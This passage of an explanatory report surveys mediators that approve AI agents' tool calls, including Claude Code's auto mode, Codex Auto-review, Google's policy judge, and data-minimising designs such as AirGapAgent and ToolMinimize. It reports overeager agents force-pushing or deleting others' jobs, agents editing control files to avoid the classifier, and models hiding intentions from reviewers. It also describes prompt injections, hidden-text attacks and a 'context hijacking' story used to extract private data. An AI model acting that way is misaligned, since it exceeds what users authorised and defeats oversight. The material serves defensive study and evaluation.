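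In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger, such as a deletion or an overwritten history, but treated a weak signal as consent. One user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier took that as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite colleagues' work. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as standing permission. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions, but found no version that gained more than it lost.

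Anthropic describes the 17% as a large improvement for people who had turned off all permission checks, but arguably worse for anyone who had been reading each request carefully.

### Why an independent test found 81%

Ji, Li and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich tested auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026). They wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, the scope or the risk often was not. The requests asked the agent to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The researchers decided in advance what the user had authorised in each request. For example, "Cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" covered only that user's jobs for that ticket, but the system also held other people's jobs with almost identical names.

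| Actions that changed something | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the classifier checked | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 file edits that skipped the classifier | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

The file edits account for some of the gap between 81% and 17%. In these projects, some files recorded which jobs and stored objects existed, so removing a line had the same effect as deleting the job or object itself. When the usual command was missing, the agent often edited the file instead, and tier 2 allowed the edit. Anthropic trusts such edits because users can review them later, but that reasoning suits source code better than a file that controls running jobs.

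But the classifier also missed 70% of the harmful actions it did check, so most of the gap must come from the choice of cases. Anthropic collected its 52 actions from ordinary work, while Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. A mediator often has to know who owns a job to tell those targets apart, but the classifier doesn't receive the tool results that contain this information. The launch post had warned about both ambiguous requests and missing knowledge of the user's systems.

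Ji and colleagues say the two rates aren't comparable. The 17% is a rough guide to overeager actions in everyday work, and the 81% shows what can happen when a request doesn't specify what the agent may touch. The test was also limited to simulated systems, one agent model and one run per request. Another Claude model labelled the actions, though a person agreed with 44 of the 50 labels they checked.

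When the requests concerned production systems and other high-impact targets, the classifier blocked more calls, both those it should have blocked and those it should have allowed. Its miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but its false-block rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Overall, auto mode raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely only from 29.7% to 32.8%.

### Judging a command by its effects

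A command's text may not show what the command will do, as with the planted test script described earlier. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`. In one project, this command deletes only old build files that the next build will replace, then rebuilds the program. In another, where a project file defines "clean" differently, it deletes the source code.

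The mediator Caper runs a command before deciding whether to allow it. The agent works in an isolated container with no network access. Caper saves a snapshot of the container, runs the command while recording its system calls, and withholds the output from the agent. An approving model then receives a short report on which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. If the model allows the command, the changes stay and the agent gets the output. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

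Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that destroys a file. Each task had a second version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| Check | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins with a blocked command |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's model without the report | 17.6% | 61.8% |
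| Caper's model with effects it predicted itself | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Caper | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the report, the model could reduce harm only by also refusing most harmless commands. Predicting the effects reduced harm further but blocked just as many harmless commands. With the report, the model could tell most of the twins apart. Model quality still mattered, because with a weaker model and the same kind of report, 33.3% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm.

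The auto mode figure isn't an exact measure of Anthropic's product, because the researchers replaced its classifier model with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. They also designed the twins to expose this weakness. The gap was smaller on SABER, another group's benchmark that covers a wider range of harms. Harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks without a check, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper.

Caper's median decision took 3.2 seconds, about as long as the same model took without the report. But the method only works for actions that the software can undo. A mediator can't test the email to the manager this way, because it can't take the email back once it's sent.

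### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses a second model more sparingly. The agent works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. It needs approval only for actions that cross those limits, and in Auto-review mode a separate agent decides whether to approve them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox's limits, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

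The reviewer in OpenAI's Auto-review gets more information than Anthropic's classifier. It receives the agent's visible messages and the tools' outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning, according to the product's documentation, *Auto-review*. It can also do read-only lookups. With this access, it could check who owns a job, but it could also read text an attacker has planted. Anthropic's classifier did worse with this extra material, but the two companies used different models and test sets, so their results don't settle which choice is better.

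OpenAI's reviewer refused 0.9% of a sample of requests that users had approved. It missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions. It also missed 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code or send data out. The miss rate for injections was 9.8% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included, though Trębacz and colleagues considered most of the extra misses too minor to block.

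A user can override a refusal for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer also checks the retry, and can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

### Tests before auto mode became the default

Before the default changed, Anthropic had two outside organisations attack auto mode. It worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company in the UK, on a two-week pilot and commissioned an evaluation from Trajectory Labs. Anthropic itself published both sets of results in its August post.

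Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, including whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

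Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Those attacks include some that Anthropic had used to improve the classifier, so the result on the unseen attacks is better evidence that the classifier improved in general. Anthropic cautions that the 7% doesn't apply to real use, because these attacks are more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted.

Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, running each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

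| Agent | Attacks that succeeded with the second model | Attacks that succeeded without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0.09% (average for Anthropic's latest models) |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The zero is a good result for Claude Code as a whole, but it is weak evidence of how well the classifier works, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. The Codex figures are better evidence about second models, because Auto-review prevented more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

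The comparison between the companies also needs care. Anthropic paid for the test, and OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before the results came out. Both agents used a browser tool built by Trajectory Labs, which lacked the safeguards in the companies' own browser products. However, Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, which is unlikely to have favoured Claude.

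Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is safer than constantly asking people to approve actions, but wants more independent confirmation that it resists prompt injection. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which the set-up instructions for one software package tell the agent to run a second, malicious one. Later that month, the researcher Rehberger reported a prompt injection that worked against Opus 5 in auto mode. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, reports that the main version of the attack succeeded in three of five runs. Five runs are too few to give a reliable success rate, but they show that the zero from Trajectory Labs doesn't extend to every attack.

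### Google's plain-language policies

Anthropic and OpenAI built their second models for coding agents. Google's version, called semantic governance policies, is for company agents of any kind and was in preview in November 2026. A gateway intercepts each reply from the agent's model and passes any proposed tool call to a language model that acts as judge. According to Google Cloud, the judge checks whether the call matches what the user wanted and whether it obeys rules that the company has written in plain English. The call has to pass both checks, so a user can't override a company rule by persuading the agent. The company can turn off the check on the user's intent.

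Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* describes Google's example, a finance team's agent that can search a shared drive, read files, send email and delete drafts. Its only policy is that, before the earnings release, unreleased quarterly results may go only to addresses at the company's own domain, whatever the urgency or the seniority of the person asking. The agent proposes three calls:

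1. It emails the results to the company's controller. The judge allows this.
2. It emails them to an outside investor and copies in a personal Gmail address. The judge denies this under the policy.
3. It reads a planning document in which hidden text tells it to delete the drafts in a folder of forecasts, and it tries to do so. The judge denies this because the user didn't ask for it and no policy permits deletions.

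A Cedar rule could check the domain just as well, and would give the same answer every time. The judge is useful for the rest of the policy, which requires judging whether an email contains unreleased results that may be paraphrased. It could also apply a rule such as "don't mention health in messages to colleagues unless the user asks you to". That rule should stop the email about chemotherapy and let the shorter one through. But the judge can only allow or deny, so the agent would have to write the shorter email itself.

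Google warns that verdicts may vary because they come from a language model. It recommends using the policies alongside other controls and starting with a trial period in which the judge records its verdicts without enforcing them. The judge also needs the relevant facts. In the finance example, the agent's instructions must include the date of the earnings release, or the judge can't determine whether the policy still applies. The judge doesn't evaluate streamed replies, so Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* requires the agent to call its model without streaming.

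Google's judge reads the conversation history, which may include documents the agent has opened, so the hidden text in the third case could reach the judge as well as the agent. Google's overview gives no error rates, so readers can't compare the judge's accuracy with auto mode's.

### Should one model guard another?

The guard may have the same weaknesses as the agent. Willison points out in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that when auto mode launched, its classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 whatever model the user had chosen for the main session. If the user had also chosen Sonnet 4.6 for the agent, the same model proposed the calls and decided whether to approve them. Text that fooled the agent might also fool the guard, and both might misread a vague request in the same way.

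Anthropic's main answer is that the classifier and the agent read different text. The classifier never receives the web page that diverted the agent or the agent's justifications, so neither can influence it directly. Trębacz and colleagues add that the two have different jobs. An agent under pressure to finish a task may treat approval as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run.

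A guard from another company would address the objection more directly, but the evidence suggests that this wouldn't be enough. In Wu and colleagues' test of auto mode, the agent was Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash and the classifier was OpenAI's model, but harm still occurred in 62.7% of the tasks with a hidden danger. The classifier had no way to know what the tool would do, and a guard from any company would have had the same problem. The misses that Anthropic examined came instead from a poor reading of consent. Wu and colleagues also tried a weaker guard with the same agent and the same kind of report, but a difference in ability is little evidence of how far a guard shares the agent's weaknesses, so how much shared weaknesses matter is unknown.

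Deliberate deception is harder to guard against. Trębacz and colleagues state that Auto-review doesn't defend against a model that hides its intentions, because the model could make its request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check. Auto mode can stop a deceptive agent if an action breaks a block rule, even if the agent hides its reasoning, but not if all its actions look ordinary.

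A guard can also be useful without being reliable enough to use alone. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did. But neither OpenAI nor Google presents its second model as a guarantee, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Fixed rules can handle the cases an operator can define in advance, leaving the model to judge questions of meaning that rules can't express. Willison responded to the August results by putting more effort into running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm in the wrong hands.

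## How can approval be made to depend on using the least data that achieves the goal?

To approve a shorter version of the chemotherapy email, a mediator has to check whether the same call with less data would still do what the user wanted and, if so, let only that version run. This applies the principle of data minimisation, which means using no more personal or sensitive data than the call's purpose requires, as stated by the user or declared by the agent.

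### Where the idea comes from

Article 5(1)(c) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires data minimisation, which means that organisations must limit personal data to what is necessary for the purpose of processing it. In *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI*, Webber applies the regulation to company agents and suggests that a procurement agent may not need a supplier's entire litigation files if a risk score is enough.

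*Hippocratic Databases* (Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues, 2002) proposed a way for software to enforce such a limit by requiring every query to state its purpose. Before a query runs, the database checks whether the employee may use the requested fields for that purpose, so a customer-service query that asks for card numbers fails. While the query runs, the database hides the records of anyone who hasn't agreed to the purpose. In the paper's example, Bob lets an online bookseller use his purchases to recommend books, while Alice lets it use her data only to complete her purchase. A query tagged "recommendations" therefore returns Bob's books but not Alice's.

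This is an early form of purpose-based access control. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agents, explains that such a system compares the purpose of each access with the organisation's purpose in collecting the data.

A declared purpose is unreliable because whoever writes the query also declares its purpose. Agrawal and colleagues imagine a dishonest employee who is allowed to read customers' email addresses and decides to take all of them. They would add a detector that compares each query with the usual pattern, for example fewer than 1,000 records a day. A hijacked agent could also misstate its purpose, so the user's request is a better source for the goal than the agent's account. Companies also tend to define purposes broadly, such as "improving services". Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic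 Systems*, would therefore judge whether data is necessary by the task that the user authorised.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why the recipient matters as much as the data. A flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its context, which depend on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. A patient who tells a doctor about a diagnosis expects confidentiality. If the patient's agent gives the same diagnosis to a manager, the recipient and the terms have changed.

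XACML, a standard for writing access policies, lets a permit carry obligations, which are actions that the enforcing software must take if it grants the request, such as notifying the owner of the data. Sticky policies, which Lahjouji and Colaco also cover, attach limits on use to the data, and these limits stay with it when it moves to other organisations. A conditional approval lets a call run only in a changed form or once a condition is met. An obligation to remove the diagnosis before sending the email would be an example.

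### The condition stated formally

Let *r* be the call that the agent proposes and *g* the stated goal. *V(r)* is the set of versions of the call that the mediator could let through, including *r* itself, and *D(v)* is how much version *v* discloses. The mediator approves

r* = the v in V(r) with the smallest D(v), among those that achieve g

If *r* is already that version, it runs unchanged. Otherwise the mediator either rewrites it, or denies it and suggests the smaller version for the agent to submit. A mediator that rewrites the call should report the change to the agent, because the agent might otherwise wrongly tell the user that it had explained the absence to the manager.

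The check has to rule out messages that don't achieve the goal before it compares how much data the others disclose, because an empty message always discloses the least. Lahjouji and Colaco describe the same order for statistical databases and call it utility-first privacy. An analyst specifies how accurate an answer must be, and the system gives up as little privacy as it can to reach that accuracy. Most production systems do the reverse and return the most accurate answer that a fixed privacy budget allows. In the taxi example, a fixed budget too small for a street address would prevent the ride.

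Comparing two disclosures is simple when the only difference is that one leaves something out. But the hospital's name and its street address are separate facts. To rank a message with the name against one with the address, the mediator needs a scale, and any scale involves a judgement about which facts are more sensitive.

The condition also sets no upper limit on how much data can be disclosed. An application for life insurance may need a full medical history, and a user who knew that might rather not apply. The condition does not test whether the goal is acceptable either, so the operator still needs rules that forbid some disclosures altogether.

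### Forms of conditional approval

| Form | What the agent requests or proposes | What the mediator lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer records | All appointments in October | Thursday's appointments |
| Fewer fields | The whole calendar entry | Its location and start time |
| A coarser value | A weather forecast for a street address | A forecast for the city |
| A yes/no answer | Thursday's entries, to see whether the user is free at 14:30 | "No" |
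| A substitute value | The user's email address, for a form that only checks the format | A made-up address |
| Release in stages | A mortgage applicant's salary and assets | The salary, then the assets if the salary turns out to be low |
| A demand for a reason | The user's date of birth, to book a taxi | Nothing until the agent gives a reason that fits the request |

Agrawal and colleagues describe cases where a company can meet its goal with less data. In their mortgage example, the lender needs to know an applicant's assets only if the salary is below a threshold, so whether one field is necessary depends on the value of another. If the lender sorts salaries into just three bands, it needs only the band. If a company's queries only test whether a customer has children, it can store a yes or no instead of the number. The researchers propose finding such cases by analysing past queries,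 but warn that a program's code may hide which data it actually uses. They left the general task of generating the smallest query that solves a given problem to future research.

Each form of data minimization can defeat the goal if the mediator uses it in the wrong place. A made-up email address is harmless in a web form that only checks the format, but if a receipt is sent to that address, the user won't get it. A coarser value can also make the recipient suspect that the user is hiding something.

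### Data entering the agent and data leaving it

The taxi request can disclose the diagnosis twice. The company that runs the model receives it when the harness adds the calendar entry to the conversation, and the manager receives it when the agent sends the email. Services such as OpenRouter may also receive it, because they forward requests to model companies and can inspect the prompts and tool data, as Kochar and colleagues point out.

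Mediators built for security tend to allow the calendar call. Auto mode doesn't send read-only calls to its classifier, and the best version of the intent-graph check exempted reads of the user's own data. These exemptions make sense for security but not for data minimisation, because the read itself gives the diagnosis to the model's operator and makes it available for every later call. AgentBouncer's arbiter does consider whether a file access is necessary, but once it approves a read, the program can read the whole file.

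A mediator can reduce the data an agent receives by narrowing the call before it runs or by trimming the reply. If the calendar tool accepts a list of fields, the mediator can request only the location and start time. If the tool always returns whole entries, the mediator has to remove the other fields before the model receives the reply. Kochar and colleagues propose to do this in MCP with Interceptors, control points that can observe, filter or change traffic.

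Neither method covers what users type themselves. If the user had written "I have chemotherapy on Thursday, so book me a taxi", the model would have received the diagnosis without any tool call. Ngong, Kadhe and colleagues address this in *Protecting Users From Themselves* by trying to keep people from telling a chatbot more than is relevant.

An operator needs to check outgoing data as well, because the agent sometimes has good reason to read private details. If the user also asked what to bring to the appointment, the agent would need to know about the treatment and could then mention it to the manager.

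### AirGapAgent chooses the data before the conversation starts

*AirGapAgent*, by Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues at Google (2024), presents an influential design for incoming data. They studied a personal agent that holds a user's profile and answers questions from an outsider, such as a restaurant taking a booking. The restaurant needs a name and a phone number, but not the user's medical history.

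An attacker can try to mislead the agent about the situation, which Bagdasarian and colleagues call context hijacking. In one of their examples, the attacker writes that aliens have invaded and that truthful answers will save the Earth, then asks for the user's age. One model accepted the story and reasoned that revealing the age was a minor sacrifice. The researchers argue that context hijacking is harder to prevent than the theft of a fixed secret, because there is always some context in which the user would want to share the data, as when a doctor needs medical details.

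AirGapAgent separates the choice of data from the conversation:

1. The user states the task before the agent contacts anyone.
2. A language model called the minimiser considers each field of the profile and decides whether the task justifies sharing it.
3. The minimiser copies the permitted fields into a smaller profile.
4. Another language model talks to the outsider with only that smaller profile.

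If *U* is the full profile, *M* the minimiser and *A* the model that holds the conversation, then

U_min = M(task, U)

answer = A(question, task, U_min)

The outsider's question never reaches *M*. An attacker can still fool *A*, but *A* can reveal only what is in *U_min*. If an honest outsider needs another field, the request goes to the user, who can approve just that field.

Bagdasarian and colleagues tested this with 20 invented profiles of 26 fields each and eight tasks, such as booking a restaurant table or answering a recruiter's questions. Gemini Ultra labelled which fields were appropriate for each task, and the researchers inspected the labels. In the table below, utility is the share of appropriate questions the agent answered correctly, and privacy is the share of inappropriate questions for which it kept the data private. The results come from an easier subset of 20 fields and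 six tasks.

| Model | Design | Utility, ordinary questions | Privacy, ordinary questions | Privacy, context hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | Full profile | 98.9% | 94.4% | 45.2% |
| Gemini Ultra | AirGapAgent | 88.7% | 97.2% | 96.7% |
| Gemini Pro | Full profile | 74.1% | 95.7% | 37.6% |
| Gemini Pro | AirGapAgent | 65.5% | 97.6% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4 | Full profile | 79.6% | 93.8% | 31.4% |
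| GPT-4 | AirGapAgent | 78.9% | 97.0% | 86.8% |
| Mistral Large | Full profile | 87.1% | 88.9% | 34.8% |
| Mistral Large | AirGapAgent | 83.2% | 95.7% | 90.9% |

With ordinary questions, the minimiser improved privacy by only two to seven percentage points, and with Gemini Ultra it reduced utility by ten points. It improved privacy much more when the agent was under attack. Newer models may be less easily fooled by false claims about aliens, which would shrink that benefit, but the limit on what the agent can reveal holds even if the model is fooled.

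The minimiser needs a specific goal. When Bagdasarian and colleagues gave it only a broad domain, such as health or scheduling, average privacy fell from 96.8% to 68.6%, even with ordinary questions. Privacy fell from 99.7% to 56.7% for a flu vaccine booking but stayed at 100% for a doctor's appointment. "Book me a taxi to my appointment on Thursday" is specific enough to limit what data the agent needs, but "sort out my week" would justify access to almost any of the user's data.

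A fixed list of private fields couldn't replace the minimiser. The user's home address was labelled inappropriate for all eight tasks, but booking a taxi home would require it, and no field was appropriate for every task. Some of the labels are also debatable, such as labelling holiday preferences appropriate for a job interview on the grounds that an employer may need to plan shifts.

This design would be hard to use on the calendar for two reasons. The profiles consist of separate named fields, while the calendar entry is one line of text that the minimiser would have to split up. The design also treats all the user's data as trusted, so hidden instructions in a calendar invitation could reach the minimiser.

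### How often agents put too much in a call

Li and Xu (2026), in *ToolMinimize*, first measured how often agents include unnecessary sensitive data in outgoing tool calls. They wrote 20 everyday requests that contained personal details, such as asking the agent to email a manager about a day off. They gave each request to three models twice, once with ordinary instructions and once with explicit instructions and examples on minimising sensitive data, for a total of 120 API calls. The table shows the share of tool calls that contained at least one unnecessary sensitive item.

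| Model | Ordinary instructions | Privacy instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0% | 76.2% |

In the request for a day off, all three models told the manager about the user's "severe anxiety and panic attacks since the layoffs". Some requests, including searches about addiction and directions from the user's home to a rehabilitation clinic, led to over-sharing regardless of the instructions.

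Every request in the test gave the model something to over-share, so these rates would overstate how often models over-share in ordinary use. All three models date from 2024, and current ones may do so less. But instructions to the agent were an unreliable safeguard in this test, especially with Llama.

### ToolMinimize rewrites the call

ToolMinimize is a mediator that receives each call after the agent has written it and processes it in four steps.

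1. **Classify.** Text patterns and lookup lists find sensitive items and sort them into ten categories. The lists also catch some indirect clues, so the name of a cancer hospital counts as health data and "bankruptcy attorney" as financial data.
2. **Score.** A formula gives the call a privacy cost.
3. **Analyse.** The mediator uses the tool's schema, the formal description of its arguments, to decide what is necessary. The schema may carry a note that a weather service needs only a city. Without such notes, ToolMinimize treats required fields as necessary and optional ones as unnecessary, and it adds special rules for common tools such as calendars and maps.
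4. **Rewrite.** It removes an item, makes it less precise, substitutes an invented value or shortens it. If the process fails, it blocks the call by default.

The privacy cost of a call is a sum over the sensitive items in it:

PC = Σ S × E × N

*S* is sensitivity, from 1 to 4. Health data, financial data and direct identifiers such as phone numbers score 4, locations score 3 and schedules score 2. *E* is exposure, which depends on who runs the tool. It is 0.2 for software on the user's own device, 0.5 for a remote service from the same provider, 0.8 for an outside company with a data-protection contract and 1.0 for one without. *N* is 1 if the item is unnecessary and 0 if it is necessary.

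Li and Xu give the example of a user who wants the weather near an oncologist's office. The agent sends the weather service "Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, 1275 York Ave, NY 10065". The hospital's name carries a penalty of 4, the street address 3 and the postcode 3, for a total of 10. ToolMinimize replaces this with "New York, NY", which is all the service needs, and the penalty falls to 0.

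### How well the rewriting worked

Li and Xu ran 90 scenarios through live versions of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B, which produced 307 tool calls. ToolMinimize reduced the privacy cost by 90.0%, 92.0% and 81.2% respectively. The median delay was only 1.77 milliseconds because this version uses no language model. An optional step, in which GPT-4o judges whether each sensitive item is essential to the task, raised the reductions to between 85.1% and 95.6% but took about 800 milliseconds per call.

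The formula counts only the items that the classifier finds. The classifier found 43.5% of direct identifiers with text patterns alone and 73.9% with added software for recognising names, which took an extra 26 milliseconds. Items the classifier misses go out unchanged and add nothing to the score, so a 90% lower score doesn't mean 90% less sensitive data.

Reducing what a call discloses can also stop it from working. Li and Xu count all 307 rewritten calls as valid because each kept the right format and every field marked as necessary. But when they ran 20 scenarios against simulated tools, only 16 gave equivalent results. The other four involved maps, and ToolMinimize had removed addresses that the route depended on. On 50 scenarios from outside the benchmark, measured disclosure fell by 89.1%, but only 60% of the scenarios kept everything they needed. In terms of the formal condition,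 the mediator had chosen the version that disclosed least from a set that included versions that failed the goal.

ToolMinimize also rewrote calls in two of 20 harmless scenarios, so it can interfere when there is nothing to protect. Blocking calls instead of rewriting them would disrupt far more tasks. In Li and Xu's simulated comparison, only 3% of scenarios finished when a check blocked every call carrying highly sensitive data to an outside tool.

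The study gives little support for a rule such as "ask the user whenever the privacy cost is above 8", since a call that scores 8 isn't reliably worse than one that scores 4. Three language models rated the harm of 73 calls, and their ratings didn't rise with the privacy cost, even when GPT-4o had judged each item separately. This may be partly because the models rated nearly every call as serious. Li and Xu designed the score to rank methods of protection, and that ranking stayed the same when they varied the weights in 110 ways. The score can also show that leaving an item out improves a call, if nothing else in the call changes.

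### Scoring the taxi and the email

The scores below are illustrative. They use Li and Xu's sensitivity levels but define *E* differently. In ToolMinimize, *E* depends on who runs the tool, which for an email is the mail service. Here it depends on who receives the data, because the user probably cares more about what the manager learns. *E* is 1.0 for both the taxi firm and the manager.

Suppose the agent gives the taxi firm the destination "Riverside Cancer Hospital, 12 Mill Road". The driver needs the street address but can find it without the name:

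```
hospital's name   4 × 1.0 × 1 = 4
street address    3 × 1.0 × 0 = 0
total                           4
```

The long version of the email costs more, because the manager needs only the time of the absence:

```
chemotherapy        4 × 1.0 × 1 = 4
doctor's name       4 × 1.0 × 1 = 4
hospital's name     4 × 1.0 × 1 = 4
Thursday afternoon  2 × 1.0 × 0 = 0
total                            12
```

The next table compares these calls with other versions. The last column shows the cost if the mediator treats a whole required field as necessary, so *N* is 0 for everything in it.

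| Version | Achieves the goal? | Cost, judging each item | Cost, judging the whole field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi to "Riverside Cancer Hospital, 12 Mill Road" | Yes | 4 | 0 |
| Taxi to "12 Mill Road" | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Taxi to "city centre" | No | 0 | 0 |
| "I'll be out on Thursday afternoon for chemotherapy with Dr Okafor at Riverside Cancer Hospital." | Yes | 12 | 0 |
| "I'll be out on Thursday afternoon for a hospital appointment." | Yes | 4 | 0 |
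| "I'll be out on Thursday afternoon." | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| "I'll be out at some point this week." | No | 0 | 0 |

The mediator makes the right choice for both calls if it first rules out the versions that fail and then judges each item of data separately. If it judges the whole field at once, every version looks equally good, because an email needs a body, the schema therefore marks the body as required, and everything in the body counts as necessary, including the mention of chemotherapy.

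Li and Xu had this problem in one test, where 18 of 73 calls had a cost of 0 before any rewriting. All 18 were emails or messages. After they added the step in which GPT-4o judges each item, ToolMinimize removed all the unnecessary items it had detected from the 14 emails and seven messages in their scenarios. The step also corrected some mistakes with maps, where the reduction fell from 100% to 80% because GPT-4o classed a route's start and destination as necessary.

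The zero for "12 Mill Road" means that the text contains nothing unnecessary, but the taxi firm can still look up the address and find a cancer hospital. Leaving out the hospital's name keeps the word "cancer" off the driver's screen and out of the booking record, which may be enough if nobody looks further. It gives little protection against a firm that analyses its customers' destinations. The formula doesn't capture this risk because it scores the address as a location and adds nothing for what a reader can infer from it.

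The agent might be able to book the taxi while disclosing less. The taxi could stop at a nearby corner, though a patient on chemotherapy may not manage the walk. The agent could choose a firm with a stricter data contract, which would lower *E*, or book without the user's name if the firm allows it. Li and Xu conclude that when the destination itself is sensitive, the most a mediator can safely do without involving the user is reduce it to the neighbourhood. A taxi given only the neighbourhood would probably drop the passenger in the wrong street.

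### What the mediator sees and what it should forget

A mediator has to read a diagnosis before it can remove it. To judge an outgoing call, it needs the user's goal, the full arguments, the recipient and a description of what the tool requires. AirGapAgent's minimiser has access to the user's whole profile, which is more than the agent it protects receives. The minimiser uses only field names to decide what to share, so an operator could withhold the values from it and have ordinary code copy the selected ones. That wouldn't work for the calendar entry, where the address and the diagnosis are in the same line of text.

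Where the mediator runs also matters. ToolMinimize's patterns can run on the operator's own machine, but the optional step sends the sensitive items to GPT-4o for a judgement, so OpenAI receives the details the mediator is meant to withhold. This adds little exposure if the agent already runs on an OpenAI model, but otherwise OpenAI becomes a new recipient. A small model on the operator's own machine would avoid this, if its judgements were good enough.

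The mediator's own logs can leak private data. If it saves each call before and after rewriting, the log will collect in one place every private detail that the mediator withheld from others. *SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a proposed security extension of MCP, would keep complete audit logs so that people can trace all important actions from start to finish. Kochar and colleagues would instead limit the record of an agent's actions to what the task requires. In one of their prototypes, an agent researched a phone on the sites of eight publishers. When the user turned on a privacy preference, the publishers that honoured it stopped logging, but the model provider's software still recorded which publishers the agent had contacted, in what order and with what queries. A mediator handles the same traffic, so it could easily keep the same record.

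For most purposes, the log can leave out the values:

```
{
  "time": "2026-10-12T10:04:31Z",
  "tool": "send_email",
  "decision": "rewrite",
  "reason": "detail not needed for goal",
  "removed": ["health", "direct identifier", "health"]
}
```

An operator could use such entries to count how often the mediator rewrites emails and to notice if it suddenly starts removing twice as much. But the entry still shows that the user's email contained health data, so the operator should restrict who can read the log and delete old entries. Webber mentions 30 days as a typical retention period for data that an organisation must keep after an agent has finished with it.

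Not storing a value is easier than deleting it later because, as Agrawal and colleagues point out, a record can survive in a database's logs and recovery copies even after someone deletes it from the main table. If investigators need the original wording to review disputed decisions, the operator can store it separately in encrypted form for a few days. To apply a rule such as "no external email after reading medical records", the mediator only needs to keep in its working memory the fact that the agent has opened a medical record, and it can discard the record itself.

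## How well can anyone tell which data a task needs?

A mediator has to identify which versions of a call would still achieve the goal before it can approve the one that discloses the least. That was easy for the email to the manager but is harder for most tasks. Kochar and colleagues list three obstacles, which they credit to *Open and Emergent Problems in Agentic Privacy and Security*, a 2026 Google technical report by Bagdasarian, Tsai and others.

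### Three obstacles

A request in plain language doesn't specify which data it requires. "Book me a taxi to my appointment" clearly needs an address and a time. It may also need the user's phone number, or a note that the user can't manage stairs, but reasonable people could disagree about both. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that an agent may turn one instruction into actions across several services, so it is hard to identify in advance which privacy norms apply.

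Data also stay in the model's context once the agent has read them, as the diagnosis does when the model writes the email.

Some needs become clear only during the task. If Thursday's entry said "usual place, 14:30", the agent would have to look for the address in older entries or in the user's email. An operator who had allowed access only to Thursday's entry would block the task. Opening the whole mailbox in advance would give the agent far too much data, and asking the user at every step would be tiresome.

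### Searching for the least a model needs

Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, measured how much personal detail a prompt can lose before a chatbot's answer gets worse. They treat each detail in one of three ways, from least to most protective: retain it, abstract it ("New York" becomes "a city in the U.S.") or redact it, leaving only a placeholder. A prompt with ten details has 3¹⁰ (59,049) versions, so they search for the best one instead of testing them all.

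Suppose a user asks, "Will I need a coat on the way to chemotherapy in Bristol on 15 October?" The search would go like this:

1. It tests each detail separately, leaving the others unchanged. Redacting "chemotherapy" does no harm. Redacting "Bristol" spoils the answer, but "a city in south-west England" is good enough, and so is "mid-October" for the date. If both redacting and abstracting a detail had failed, the search would have kept the original wording from then on.
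2. It combines the strongest protection that worked for each detail and tests the result.
3. If the combination is too vague, the search creates new versions, each revealing one detail by one more step, and puts them in a priority queue. This is a list that always supplies the highest-ranked item next, in this case the version that reveals least.
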